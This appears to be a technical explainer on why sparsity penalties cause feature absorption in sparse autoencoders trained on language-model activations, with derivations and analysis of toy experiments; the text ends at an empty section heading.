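# Why sparsity penalties make sparse autoencoders absorb hierarchical features

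## Sparse autoencoders, sparsity penalties and features that imply one another

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can understand. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes for one piece of text, typically a token (a word or a fragment of a word). Each number is the output of one neuron, and individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting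 the directions overlap a little.

If that is right, an activation is approximately a sum of a few directions, one for each concept present in the text. An SAE is meant to recover these directions from the activations, without labels. Early papers used "feature" for both the concept in the model and the unit that the SAE learns. In later work, a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction, and a latent is one hidden unit of the SAE, which may or may not match a feature.

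Feature absorption is a systematic mismatch between when a latent fires and when its concept is present. It arises when one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". The latent for the specific concept takes on the general concept's direction, and the general latent stops firing wherever the specific concept is present.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list z, with one entry per latent:

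z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix W_enc is the encoder direction of one latent. The latent fires if the dot product of x and that row, plus the latent's entry in the bias b_enc, is positive. The list z is usually much longer than x. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

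x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction d_i of latent i. When the latent fires with strength z_i, it adds (or "writes") the vector z_i d_i to the reconstruction x̂.

In the standard design, a latent's encoder and decoder directions are separate parameters, so they can differ, as they do in absorption. The encoder direction detects a feature amid interference from other features, while the decoder direction reproduces it. In a replication published alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two directions (1 would mean they point the same way).

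Training adjusts all these weights to lower a loss with two terms, averaged over a large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty S(z) that grows with latent activity. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error. The loss does not compare the latents with the model's features. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of the activations also uses the model's own concepts, but when absorption occurs, it does not.

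### How an SAE enforces sparsity

The oldest penalty in this line of work is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations. It has a useful gradient, so training can lower it gradually by weakening latents. But it increases with the strength of the activations as well as the number of active latents. Suppose a single latent with activation z and a decoder direction of length 1 has to reproduce a feature of size m. Its share of the loss is (m − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is smallest at z = m − λ/2, so the latent systematically underestimates the feature, an effect called shrinkage.

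The L1 penalty also needs a constraint on the decoder. Dividing a latent's encoder direction and bias by 10 and multiplying its decoder direction by 10 reduces its activation to a tenth, and so cuts its L1 penalty by 90 per cent. The latent still fires on the same inputs and adds the same vector to the reconstruction. Without a constraint, training could repeat this rescaling indefinitely, shrinking activations and growing decoder directions with no gain in sparsity. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at unit norm (length 1).

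An alternative is to weight each activation by the length of its decoder direction, which makes the penalty the sum of z_i ‖d_i‖. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out that rescaling does not change this penalty, so the constraint is unnecessary. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) shows that the two versions have the same optimal solutions up to scaling. In both, the penalty on a latent equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, and the calculation of how much absorption reduces the total penalty depends on this.

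L0 is the number of latents active on an input. An L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every active latent, however strongly it fires, so it does not shrink activations, and rescaling them does not lower it. It is harder to train with because the count stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

JumpReLU SAEs, introduced by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, avoid this difficulty. Each latent has its own threshold θ, and the activation function passes values above θ unchanged and sets values below it to zero. This separates whether a latent is active from how active it is. With a plain ReLU, weak spurious activations can be removed only by lowering the latent's bias, which also lowers its response to the real feature. To train the thresholds against an L0 penalty, the method uses an approximate gradient (a "straight-through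 estimator") that is non-zero only when a latent's input falls in a narrow window around its threshold. The penalty acts directly only on the thresholds, while the remaining weights are trained purely for reconstruction, so it can affect the encoder and decoder directions only indirectly.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, uses this activation and penalty, as does *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

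TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. For each input, they keep the K largest latent pre-activations and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK instead keeps the K × B largest across a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise before the activation function. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs kept their sparsity because the cap enforces it, but a JumpReLU SAE with a target of 256 active latents fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, even though its loss penalised any distance from the target.

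These designs limit different things, but each favors describing an input with fewer latents. Under a penalty, leaving a latent inactive lowers the sparsity term of the loss. Under a cap on the number of active latents, it lets another latent be used to reduce the reconstruction error.

### Parent and child features

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines two features as hierarchical if the presence of one, the child f_C, always entails the presence of the other, the parent f_P. In its running example, the parent is "starts with S" and the child is "short". The implication runs one way, since most words that start with S are not "short". Such pairs are easy to find. "Dog" implies "starts with D", and "algebra" implies "mathematics".

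Three probabilities describe how often the features of a pair occur together and apart.

| Symbol | Features present | Example token | Value in a strict hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_PC | parent and child | "short" | above zero |
| q_P | parent alone | "snake" | above zero |
| q_C | child alone | none, as "short" always starts with S | zero |

The remaining inputs, such as the token "dog", contain neither feature. The parent is present in a share q_PC + q_P of all inputs, and the child in a share q_PC + q_C. In a strict hierarchy the child's share is just q_PC, so the parent is always more common. The zero in the last row matters most for absorption.

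### What absorption looks like

Suppose an SAE has two latents for this pair of features. An interpretability researcher wants a solution that gives each feature its own latent. The absorbed solution also uses two latents, but differently.

| Solution | Latent | Fires when | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | parent latent | the token starts with S | f_P |
| Wanted | child latent | the token is "short" | f_C |
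| Absorbed | parent latent | the token starts with S and is not "short" | f_P |
| Absorbed | child latent | the token is "short" | f_P + f_C |

In both solutions, the parent latent fires on "snake" and writes f_P. On "short", the wanted solution activates both latents, and their contributions add up to f_P + f_C. The absorbed solution activates only the child latent, which writes the same sum. Both solutions reconstruct the inputs perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty makes training favour one over the other. The absorbed solution has the lower penalty because it uses one active latent instead of two. With an L1 penalty and unit-norm decoders, absorption lowers the penalty on "short" by less than half, because the child latent has to fire more strongly to write the longer vector.

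If an input contained the child without the parent, the absorbed child latent would cause an error by adding f_P to the reconstruction when the input lacked it. In a strict hierarchy, q_C is zero and no such input exists.

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the exception in the third row. Let f_P and f_C be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the parent latent have encoder direction f_P − f_C and no bias. On the input f_P, the latent's pre-activation is 1, so it fires. On f_P + f_C, its pre-activation is 1 − 1 = 0, so it does not fire. Its decoder direction can still be exactly f_P, so a researcher who inspected only the decoder would see a clean "starts with S" latent.

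Absorption is a problem for interpretability because the usual way of interpreting a latent doesn't reveal it. Researchers look at the inputs on which the latent fires most strongly, and on all of those an absorbed parent latent behaves as its label predicts. It fails by not firing on some inputs where it should, and few people check the inputs where a latent doesn't fire. Anyone using it to detect "starts with S" would miss "short" without warning, as Chanin and colleagues found with a latent from the Gemma Scope collection. They raise the same concern about latents that seem to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where there is no complete list of correct answers to check against.

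The table shows full absorption. In partial absorption, the child latent contains only part of the parent direction, and the parent latent fires too weakly or fails to fire on some of the inputs.

### How absorption differs from feature splitting

Feature splitting is an older observation, and Bricken and colleagues named it. As they enlarged the dictionary (the set of decoder directions), groups of more specific latents replaced single general ones. With 512 latents, one fired on all text in base64, an encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three fired on base64, and with 16,384, many more did. Of the three, one tended to fire on letters in base64 strings and another on digits. The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed that it responded to strings that decode to ASCII text. Together, the three seemed to cover what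 the single latent had covered.

Splitting of this kind is not necessarily harmful. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". Each follows a rule that a person can state, and a researcher who needs the general concept can combine them. They class absorption as a problematic form of splitting. The general latent still looks general but has exceptions that appear arbitrary, and the missing cases belong to latents that a researcher looking for spelling latents would not think to include, such as one that appears to be about the word "short".

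### Where the idea came from

The argument that sparsity might favour mixtures of features predates the term "absorption". In February 2024, Demian Till's LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) considered a model with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE could learn one latent per feature, but Till argued that it might instead learn one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for their combination, leaving out feature 3. The SAE would then poorly reconstruct inputs that contain feature 3, but if these are rare enough and λ is large enough, the lower sparsity penalty on the common combination outweighs the reconstruction error.

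Adding latents to the SAE may not solve the problem. Till accepted that a fourth latent would probably capture feature 3 if the proportions stayed fixed. If they vary, however, the SAE may use the extra latents for more mixtures of features 1 and 2. He interpreted feature splitting in the same way. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose could combine two simpler features, one for the token "the" and one for the mathematical context, rather than be evidence of a finer concept in the model.

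A commenter asked whether any encoder could implement such a scheme, since an input with feature 1 alone also points partly along the combined direction. The replies included an example with features at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its encoder directions are (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the (1, 1) latent has a bias of −1, so each of the three possible inputs activates exactly one latent.

In Till's example, both common features also occur alone, so their combination needs a third latent, and the SAE has to drop another feature to make room for it. In a strict hierarchy, the child never appears without its parent, so the SAE can turn the child's latent into one for the combination without dropping any feature.

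Chanin and colleagues came to the hierarchical case while measuring how reliably SAE latents identify a token's first letter, a task where the correct answer is always known. They found latents that seemed to track a letter but failed on scattered words. In their September 2024 paper, they named this effect feature absorption and attributed it to the sparsity objective acting on hierarchical features.

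## Computing what the penalty saves when the parent is folded into the child

The wanted and absorbed solutions reconstruct the inputs equally well, but training changes weights in small steps, so the loss between them matters too. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues connect the two solutions with a family of SAEs that differ only in a number δ, which runs from 0, where each feature has its own latent, to 1, where the child latent has fully absorbed the parent. They prove that every SAE in the family reconstructs the inputs perfectly, and that the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ rises.

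### The assumptions and the weights

The proof assumes that features are orthogonal unit vectors, and that each feature adds exactly its unit vector to the activation when present. The token "snake" therefore produces f_P, and "short" produces f_P + f_C. The hierarchy is strict, so q_C = 0. The SAE has a ReLU encoder and no biases. Every other feature already has its own latent, which does not respond to f_P or f_C, so the calculation can ignore those features.

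The two remaining latents have these weights:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | f_P − δf_C | f_P |
| Child latent | f_C | f_C + δf_P |

As δ increases, the child latent's decoder direction gains more of the parent direction, and the parent latent's encoder direction gains an equal negative response to the child. The child's encoder direction and the parent's decoder direction stay the same.

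### Reconstruction error along the path

A strict hierarchy permits three kinds of input. On f_P alone, the latents' activations are:

z_P = ReLU((f_P − δf_C) · f_P) = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1

z_C = ReLU(f_C · f_P) = 0

The parent latent writes f_P and the child latent writes nothing, so the reconstruction is exact. On f_P + f_C, the activations are:

z_P = ReLU((f_P − δf_C) · (f_P + f_C)) = ReLU(1 − δ) = 1 − δ

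z_C = ReLU(f_C · (f_P + f_C)) = 1

The ReLU changes nothing in the first line because δ is at most 1. The decoder then adds up the two contributions:

x̂ = (1 − δ)f_P + (f_C + δf_P) = f_P + f_C

The parent latent supplies 1 − δ of the parent direction and the child latent supplies the remaining δ. On an input with neither feature, both latents are inactive. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every δ between 0 and 1, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another.

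The two changes have to happen together. If only the child's decoder direction changed, the SAE's reconstruction on "short" would contain too much of the parent direction, and if only the parent's encoder direction changed, it would contain too little. Either way, the squared error would be δ².

### The L1 cost

On an input with both features, the activations sum to (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ. On an input with the parent alone, they sum to 1, and on the rest to 0. Weighting each sum by how often the input occurs gives the average L1 penalty:

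S(δ) = q_PC(2 − δ) + q_P

The derivative of the penalty with respect to δ is −q_PC, so if the child ever occurs, the penalty decreases as δ increases and is lowest at full absorption (δ = 1). Going from no absorption to full absorption reduces the penalty from 2q_PC + q_P to q_PC + q_P, which lowers the loss by λq_PC. This reduction doesn't depend on how often the parent occurs without the child, because the penalty on inputs like "snake" is the same at every δ.

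Reconstruction error is zero at every point on the path, so full absorption gives the lowest loss for any positive coefficient λ. A larger λ only increases the saving.

This changes if the child sometimes appears without the parent, which the proof excludes. When f_C appears alone, the parent latent is off and the child latent outputs f_C + δf_P, so the error is δ². Averaged over all inputs, the error is q_Cδ² and the saving is λq_PCδ. On this path, the loss is lowest at δ = λq_PC / (2q_C), or at δ = 1 if that value exceeds 1, so a stronger penalty produces more absorption until δ reaches 1. The LessWrong post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports such a dependence on penalty strength in trained SAEs with imperfect co-occurrence.

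The same reasoning explains why the SAE folds the parent into the child's latent and not the child into the parent's. If the parent latent's decoder direction gained δf_C, the SAE would wrongly add that vector to every input that contained the parent alone. The average error would be q_Pδ², and q_P is above zero whenever the parent is the more general concept.

A threshold for λ does appear in work that uses "absorption" in another sense. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies when one parent latent replaces several child latents. In its model, each child has the direction v + αr_i, where v is a shared parent direction and r_i is a unit vector specific to that child. When k children are present at once, an SAE with one latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and has an L0 penalty of λk. An SAE with only a parent latent has a penalty of λ, but it loses the child-specific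 parts, for an error of α²k. The parent-only SAE has a lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1), which is 2α² for two children. With one child, its loss is always higher. Even in the SAE with separate child latents, each latent includes the parent direction. The parent-only SAE loses the distinction between children, whereas absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense loses no information about the input.

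### Keeping the child's decoder direction at unit length

In the proof, the child latent's decoder direction grows from length 1 to √(1 + δ²), which is √2 at full absorption. The latent's activation stays at 1, so the extra length does not increase the L1 penalty. Part of the saving in the proof comes from this extra length, which unit-norm decoders are meant to prevent. Chanin and colleagues do not repeat the calculation with unit-norm decoders, so the version below is not theirs.

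Divide the child latent's decoder direction by its length, and multiply its encoder direction by the same amount:

- encoder direction: √(1 + δ²) f_C
- decoder direction: (f_C + δf_P) / √(1 + δ²)

The latent still writes f_C + δf_P on every joint input, so the reconstruction remains exact. However, its activation is now √(1 + δ²), and the L1 cost of a joint input becomes:

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

As δ rises, the first part falls and the second part grows. The derivative of the sum is −1 + δ/√(1 + δ²), which is always negative because δ is smaller than √(1 + δ²). The sum falls from 2 at δ = 0 to √2, or about 1.414, at δ = 1. The proof's conclusion therefore still holds under the constraint, but full absorption reduces the penalty by about 0.586 per joint input instead of 1.

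The saving is also no longer proportional to δ. Near δ = 0, a small increase in δ saves as much as it does in the original proof, but near δ = 1, it saves 29 per cent as much. Going halfway along the path, to δ = 0.5, gives 65 per cent of the total saving. A small increase elsewhere in the loss could therefore stop absorption more easily near the end of the path than near the start.

With unit-norm decoders, the L1 penalty is the total length of the vectors that the latents add to the reconstruction. In the wanted solution, the parent and child latents add f_P and f_C separately. These are perpendicular unit vectors, so their total length is 2. In the absorbed solution, a single latent adds f_P + f_C, which has length √2. A penalty weighted by decoder length gives the same totals, even if the decoders are not unit-norm.

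The diagram also shows how to read δ from a decoder. The child latent's decoder direction tilts from f_C towards f_P by an angle φ, where tan φ = δ. This tilt angle is 0° without absorption and 45° at full absorption.

The unit-norm formula matches at least one trained SAE. In a toy SAE with partial absorption, Chanin and colleagues recorded activations of 0.22 for the parent latent and 1.27 for the child latent on a joint input. The formula gives the same values at δ = 0.78. If the norm were free, the child latent's activation would have been 1.

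### Counting active latents instead

On a joint input, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ, so the L0 count is 2 for every δ below 1 and drops to 1 at δ = 1. The average L0 is therefore 2q_PC + q_P for every δ below 1 and q_PC + q_P at δ = 1, with or without unit norm.

The L0 penalty therefore falls only when absorption is complete. An SAE with δ = 0.9 has the same L0 penalty as one with δ = 0, although its parent latent fires at a tenth of the proper strength on "short". The penalty also provides no gradient to move training from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

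JumpReLU SAEs shorten the flat part a little, because their parent latent switches off once its pre-activation falls below the threshold θ. On "short", this happens when δ exceeds 1 − θ. The reconstruction is then missing the remaining (1 − δ)f_P, which gives an error of (1 − δ)², less than θ². Raising δ from there to 1 removes this error, because only the child latent is still writing the parent direction. But at δ = 0, the parent latent has the same pre-activation on "snake" and "short", so no threshold can switch it off on "short" and keep it on for "snake".

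A cap on the number of active latents has a different effect, because it makes the reconstruction error depend on δ. Suppose a TopK SAE can use only one latent (K = 1) for this pair of features. On a joint input, the child latent has the larger activation for any δ above 0, so the SAE keeps it and discards the parent latent. The reconstruction is f_C + δf_P, with an error of (1 − δ)². This error falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the reconstruction term alone pushes the SAE towards full absorption. This is consistent with the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in a trained BatchTopK SAE. If the cap is loose enough to allow both latents on every joint input, the reconstruction term no longer favours absorption.

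### A worked example

In the main toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the parent is present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, always with the parent, so q_PC = 0.05 and q_P = 0.20. At δ = 0, the average penalty is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 for all three versions. At δ = 1, the penalty on a joint input falls to 1, or to √2 for L1 with unit norm.

| Average penalty per input | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | Saving at δ = 1 |
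|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, free norm | 0.300 | 0.275 | 0.250 | 16.7% |
| L1, unit norm | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.271 | 9.8% |
| L0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 16.7% |

The loss multiplies these differences by λ, the L1 coefficient, which was 0.00003 in the experiment. With unit norm, full absorption would therefore lower the loss by about 0.0000009 per input. Leaving the child's direction out of the reconstruction would raise the error by 0.05, more than 50,000 times as much. A penalty this weak can't make the SAE drop a feature, but it can still determine which of two solutions the SAE learns when both reconstruct the data equally well.

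The saving is proportional to how often the child occurs. A word that made up 0.05 per cent of the inputs would save a hundredth as much as the child in the example. But a general feature such as "starts with S" has many children, and the calculation applies to each of them separately because a token can be only one word. If the SAE has latents for many S-words, the parent latent can stop firing on all of those words, and the savings add up.

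### Checking the formula for other penalties

The LessWrong post *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* gives the same proof with "animal" as the parent and "elephant" as the child. It also extends the result to penalties that use the L_p norm, which raises each activation to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. L1 is the case p = 1. For a general p, the post gives the average penalty as:

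q_PC(2 − δ)^(1/p) + q_P

This formula is not exact. The activations on a joint input are 1 − δ and 1, so the correct L_p norm is ((1 − δ)^p + 1)^(1/p). The two expressions agree when p = 1 or when δ is 0 or 1, but otherwise they differ. With p = 2 and δ = 0.5, the post's formula gives 1.22 and the correct value is 1.12.

The post also gives the penalty without the root, as a sum of p-th powers. The penalty on a joint input is then (1 − δ)^p + 1. At δ = 0 this equals 2 for every p, while the version with the root equals 2^(1/p).

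The errors do not affect the post's conclusion as long as the decoder norm is free, since both correct expressions fall as δ rises. With unit norm, the general claim needs a restriction on p. The sum of powers on a joint input becomes (1 − δ)^p + (1 + δ²)^(p/2). If p is 1 or less, this still falls until δ = 1. If p is 2, it simplifies to 2 − 2δ + 2δ², which is 2 at both ends and reaches its minimum of 1.5 at δ = 0.5. A squared penalty is therefore lowest at partial absorption, and full absorption saves nothing. SAEs rarely use a squared penalty, because it does little to push small activations to exactly zero.

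### What the proof leaves open

Chanin and colleagues compare only the SAEs on their path, and say that the conclusion about training holds if the SAE "learns or is constrained to these forms". Other weights can also produce absorption. Another LessWrong post, *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, describes an absorbing latent with a non-zero bias that also gives perfect reconstruction without the two latents ever firing together. For example, an encoder with direction f_P + f_C and bias −1 has a pre-activation of 1 on a joint input and 0 on the parent alone.

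For two features in isolation, full absorption has the lowest L1 penalty of any SAE with unit-norm decoders that reconstructs both inputs perfectly, not just of those on the path. The L1 penalty of an exact reconstruction is at least the length of the input, because a straight line is the shortest route to any point. The inputs f_P and f_P + f_C have lengths 1 and √2, and the penalties under full absorption equal those lengths. Full absorption also has the lowest possible L0, since every non-zero input needs at least one latent.

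The argument does not extend to a whole language model, where "short" appears with many other features and reaching the lower bound would take a separate latent for every combination. Dorrell derives a condition on optimal dictionaries that does not require choosing a path and covers larger sets of features.

Perfect reconstruction is also an idealisation, because an L1 penalty shrinks activations. If each activation takes its best value under unit norm, a joint input adds 2λ − λ²/2 to the loss with separate latents and √2λ − λ²/4 with full absorption. The absorbed solution has the lower loss for every λ below 2. At λ = 2 and above, shrinkage would reduce the activation of a latent for a single feature of size 1 to zero.

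Full absorption still lowers the penalty when the two features are not at right angles, though by less. If they had a cosine similarity of 0.5, their sum would have length √3, or about 1.73, and full absorption would save 0.27 per joint input instead of 0.59. The saving disappears only if the two directions are identical. The right-angle assumption matters more for the encoder, because a model with more features than dimensions cannot place them all at right angles. Other features in the text can then interfere with the exact cancellation that keeps the parent latent off.

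The assumption that feature sizes are fixed is more restrictive. A child latent with decoder direction f_C + f_P always adds the two features in equal amounts. If the strength of "starts with S" varied across uses of "short" while the strength of "short" did not, this latent alone could not reconstruct both features exactly. Either some error would remain, or the parent latent would have to fire weakly to correct it.

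The proof also considers only one child at a time. A text can be about both algebra and geometry, each of which implies mathematics. If both child latents had fully absorbed the parent, the reconstruction would include the parent twice, for an error of 1. The average reconstruction error from absorption therefore grows with the frequency of such overlaps.

A lower loss does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the absorbed solution. The proof changes the encoder and decoder together, whereas training adjusts them separately. A small extension of the free-norm model shows how training can still move both. Let the parent latent's encoder direction be f_P − af_C and the child latent's decoder direction be f_C + bf_P, with a and b starting at 0. On a joint input, the loss is (a − b)² + λ(2 − a). The penalty first raises a, which weakens the parent latent's activation. The reconstruction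 then lacks some of the parent direction, and the resulting error raises b. The gap between a and b settles near λ/4 while both increase, until the parent latent no longer activates on the joint input and b reaches 1. Under an L0 penalty, the gradient in a is zero at the same starting point, so neither a nor b changes.

This calculation holds every other weight fixed and starts with one latent per feature. Real training starts with random weights and can get stuck at a different solution. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give an example with two features and two latents, where one latent fires on both features and the other on neither. Changing the encoder slightly or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss, although a perfect solution exists. They prove that such points are common and interpret absorption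 as one of them, with one latent for "Border Collie" and another for the remaining dog breeds. In their account, absorption has a higher loss than the best solution, whereas Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss. The two analyses use different losses. Tang and colleagues leave out the sparsity penalty and approximate their loss by the error on each feature in isolation, so it does not include the reduction in penalty when parent and child occur together.

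## Training a toy model and reading absorption from its weights

The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training finds the absorbed solution. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial activations. They built the activations from features they had chosen, so they could compare every learned direction with the true one.

### The data and the two runs

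The data contains four features, which are random, mutually orthogonal unit vectors in 50 dimensions. The parent f_P appears in 25 per cent of inputs, and the other three features appear in 5 per cent each. As in the proof, each input is the sum of the unit vectors of the features present. About two thirds of the inputs contain no features and are therefore zero.

The SAE has four latents, separate encoder and decoder weights and an L1 penalty with coefficient 0.00003. Chanin and colleagues trained it on 100 million inputs with a learning rate of 0.0003, using the open-source library SAELens.

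They ran this setup twice. In the control run, all four features occur independently. In the hierarchical run, the child f_C can appear only when the parent does. It appears in 20 per cent of the inputs that contain the parent, which keeps its overall rate at 5 per cent.

| Features present | Control run | Hierarchical run |
|---|---|---|
| parent and child (q_PC) | 1.25% | 5% |
| parent alone (q_P) | 23.75% | 20% |
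| child alone (q_C) | 3.75% | 0% |

In the control run, the SAE recovered all four features, with one latent for each. The parent and child sometimes occurred together in this run, but that was not enough to cause visible absorption. This fits the earlier formula for imperfect hierarchies, δ = λq_PC / (2q_C), which gives δ = 0.000005 for these rates.

In the hierarchical run, the SAE again recovered the two unrelated features. The parent latent still wrote f_P, but now fired only when the parent was present without the child. The child latent fired on the child and wrote a mixture of f_P and f_C.

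The design rules out several other explanations. The feature directions do not overlap, so the SAE cannot have confused similar ones. It has as many latents as there are features, so it did not have to merge two features for lack of latents. The child is equally common in both runs, so its rarity cannot explain the difference between them. The two unrelated features are as rare as the child, and the SAE learned both correctly in the same run, so a training failure or an excessive penalty is unlikely.

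Full absorption is possible here because the feature sizes are fixed. When the parent's size varies, absorption is only partial. The experiment therefore shows that a strict hierarchy can cause absorption under favourable conditions, but it does not measure how common absorption is in a language model.

### Reading the encoder and decoder

To find absorption in the trained weights, Chanin and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each true feature and each latent's encoder and decoder directions. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so the first step is to match them to features. In the hierarchical run, the parent latent is the one whose decoder direction matches f_P, and the child latent is the one whose encoder direction matches f_C.

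The weights used in the proof give the following cosine similarities at the two ends of the path:

| Direction | No absorption: f_P, f_C | Full absorption: f_P, f_C |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent, encoder | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Parent latent, decoder | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Child latent, encoder | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Child latent, decoder | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |

Absorption therefore gives the parent latent's encoder a negative component along the child feature, and the child latent's decoder a positive component along the parent feature. The trained SAE had both. Its parent decoder and child encoder each still matched a single feature.

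The child latent's decoder is a better measure of the degree of absorption than the parent latent's encoder. In full absorption, the child latent must reconstruct f_P and f_C in equal amounts, which fixes its decoder's cosine similarity with each at 0.71. The parent latent's encoder can take a range of values. Without a bias, the latent stays inactive on f_P + f_C as long as its encoder's child component is opposite in sign to the parent component and at least as large. Training is unlikely to push the child component much past that threshold, because an inactive ReLU latent receives no gradient from that input.

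The asymmetry follows from the geometry of the decoder. When two decoder directions are perpendicular, the encoder can use the same directions to measure how much of each is present. The absorbed SAE's decoder directions are f_P and f_P + f_C (before scaling to unit length), which are 45° apart. If the parent latent's encoder were still f_P, the latent would also respond to the child latent's output. To avoid counting the parent twice, the parent latent's encoder has to be perpendicular to the child latent's decoder, as f_P − f_C is.

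For the same reason, the weights alone may not show whether absorption has occurred. Suppose a model had two features whose directions were 45° apart and which never occurred together. An SAE that gave each feature its own latent could have the same encoder and decoder directions as the SAE with absorption. In the toy experiment, researchers can tell the two cases apart because they know which features generated the data. In a language model, they would need other evidence that the general concept is present when its latent is inactive.

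Chanin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry might help detect absorption, but caution that it can have other causes. Superposition is one, because an encoder also has to suppress interference from overlapping features. Low similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder is therefore a reason to look for absorption, but it doesn't prove that absorption has occurred.

### Reading the activations

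The activations show the same result more directly. In a hierarchical run with the settings above, sample inputs gave these values:

| Input | Parent latent | Child latent | Sum | Sum without absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_P | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| f_P + f_C | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 2 |

On the second input, the parent latent does not activate even though the parent feature is present. The child latent reconstructs both features, and its activation of 1.42 is almost exactly the √2 (about 1.414) that the unit-norm penalty calculation predicts for full absorption.

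### Features that overlap

A second version of the toy experiment adds superposition by placing 10 features in nine dimensions and adjusting their directions to overlap as little as possible. Their cosine similarities are about 0.1 in magnitude, close to the theoretical minimum of 1/9. The parent again appears in 25 per cent of inputs, the other nine features each appear in 5 per cent, and the child appears only with the parent.

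This version used an L1 coefficient of 0.03, a thousand times the original value, because the SAE seemed to need a stronger penalty once features overlapped. The trained SAE showed the same two marks of absorption, a negative child component in the parent encoder and a mix of the parent and child features in the child decoder. The parent encoder also suppressed interference from the eight unrelated features especially strongly.

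The geometry may explain this last result. In nine dimensions, an encoder direction can be perpendicular to the eight unrelated features, but not to the child as well, so a parent latent that did not respond to the child would pick up interference from at least one other feature. An absorbed parent latent must respond negatively to the child anyway. If f_P and f_C point slightly away from each other, the direction perpendicular to the eight unrelated features responds to f_P and f_C with equal strength and opposite sign, so the responses cancel on f_P + f_C.

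Absorption therefore doesn't require perfectly perpendicular features. But the experiment doesn't show whether superposition strengthens or weakens absorption, because the penalty changed along with the geometry, and the geometry itself may favour the absorbed encoder.

### A fixed budget instead of a penalty

Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 term. They used 12 perpendicular features, because a very small SAE can fail to learn the correct features if the number of latents allowed to be active per input is large relative to its size. The parent appears in 40 per cent of inputs, and the child appears in 60 per cent of those. The other 10 features each appear independently in 15 per cent of inputs. The SAE's encoder and decoder again had a clear absorption pattern.

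The paper gives two values for the budget k. The text says k = 2, while the figure caption says k = 12. The firing rates show which value makes sense:

- The parent contributes 0.40 active features per input on average, the child 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 and the other ten 10 × 0.15 = 1.50.
- With one latent per feature, the SAE needs 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active latents per input.
- With full absorption, the parent latent is silent on the 24 per cent of inputs that contain the child, so the SAE needs only 1.90.

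A budget of 2 lies between these figures, so only the absorbed solution fits within it. A budget of 12 would allow as many active latents as there are features, so it would not push the SAE to use fewer. The value used was almost certainly k = 2, and the caption probably gives the number of features by mistake.

A fixed budget of active latents creates the same incentive for absorption as a sparsity penalty. With one latent per feature, the SAE falls short by an average of 0.14 active latents per input. Each missing activation leaves out a feature of size 1, so the average squared error is about 0.14. Absorption removes this error because it frees 0.24 activations per input, which more than covers the shortage.

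As in the earlier TopK example, the error falls gradually as absorption increases. BatchTopK discards the weakest activations first, which here are the parent latent's activations on joint inputs, so the average error per input is 0.14(1 − δ)².

A further run with k = 3 could test a prediction of this calculation. The SAE could then use more than the 2.14 active latents that the wanted solution needs, so absorption would no longer improve reconstruction. If the SAE still absorbed the parent as strongly, something other than the shortage of active latents would have to be responsible.

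### Trees of features and repeated runs

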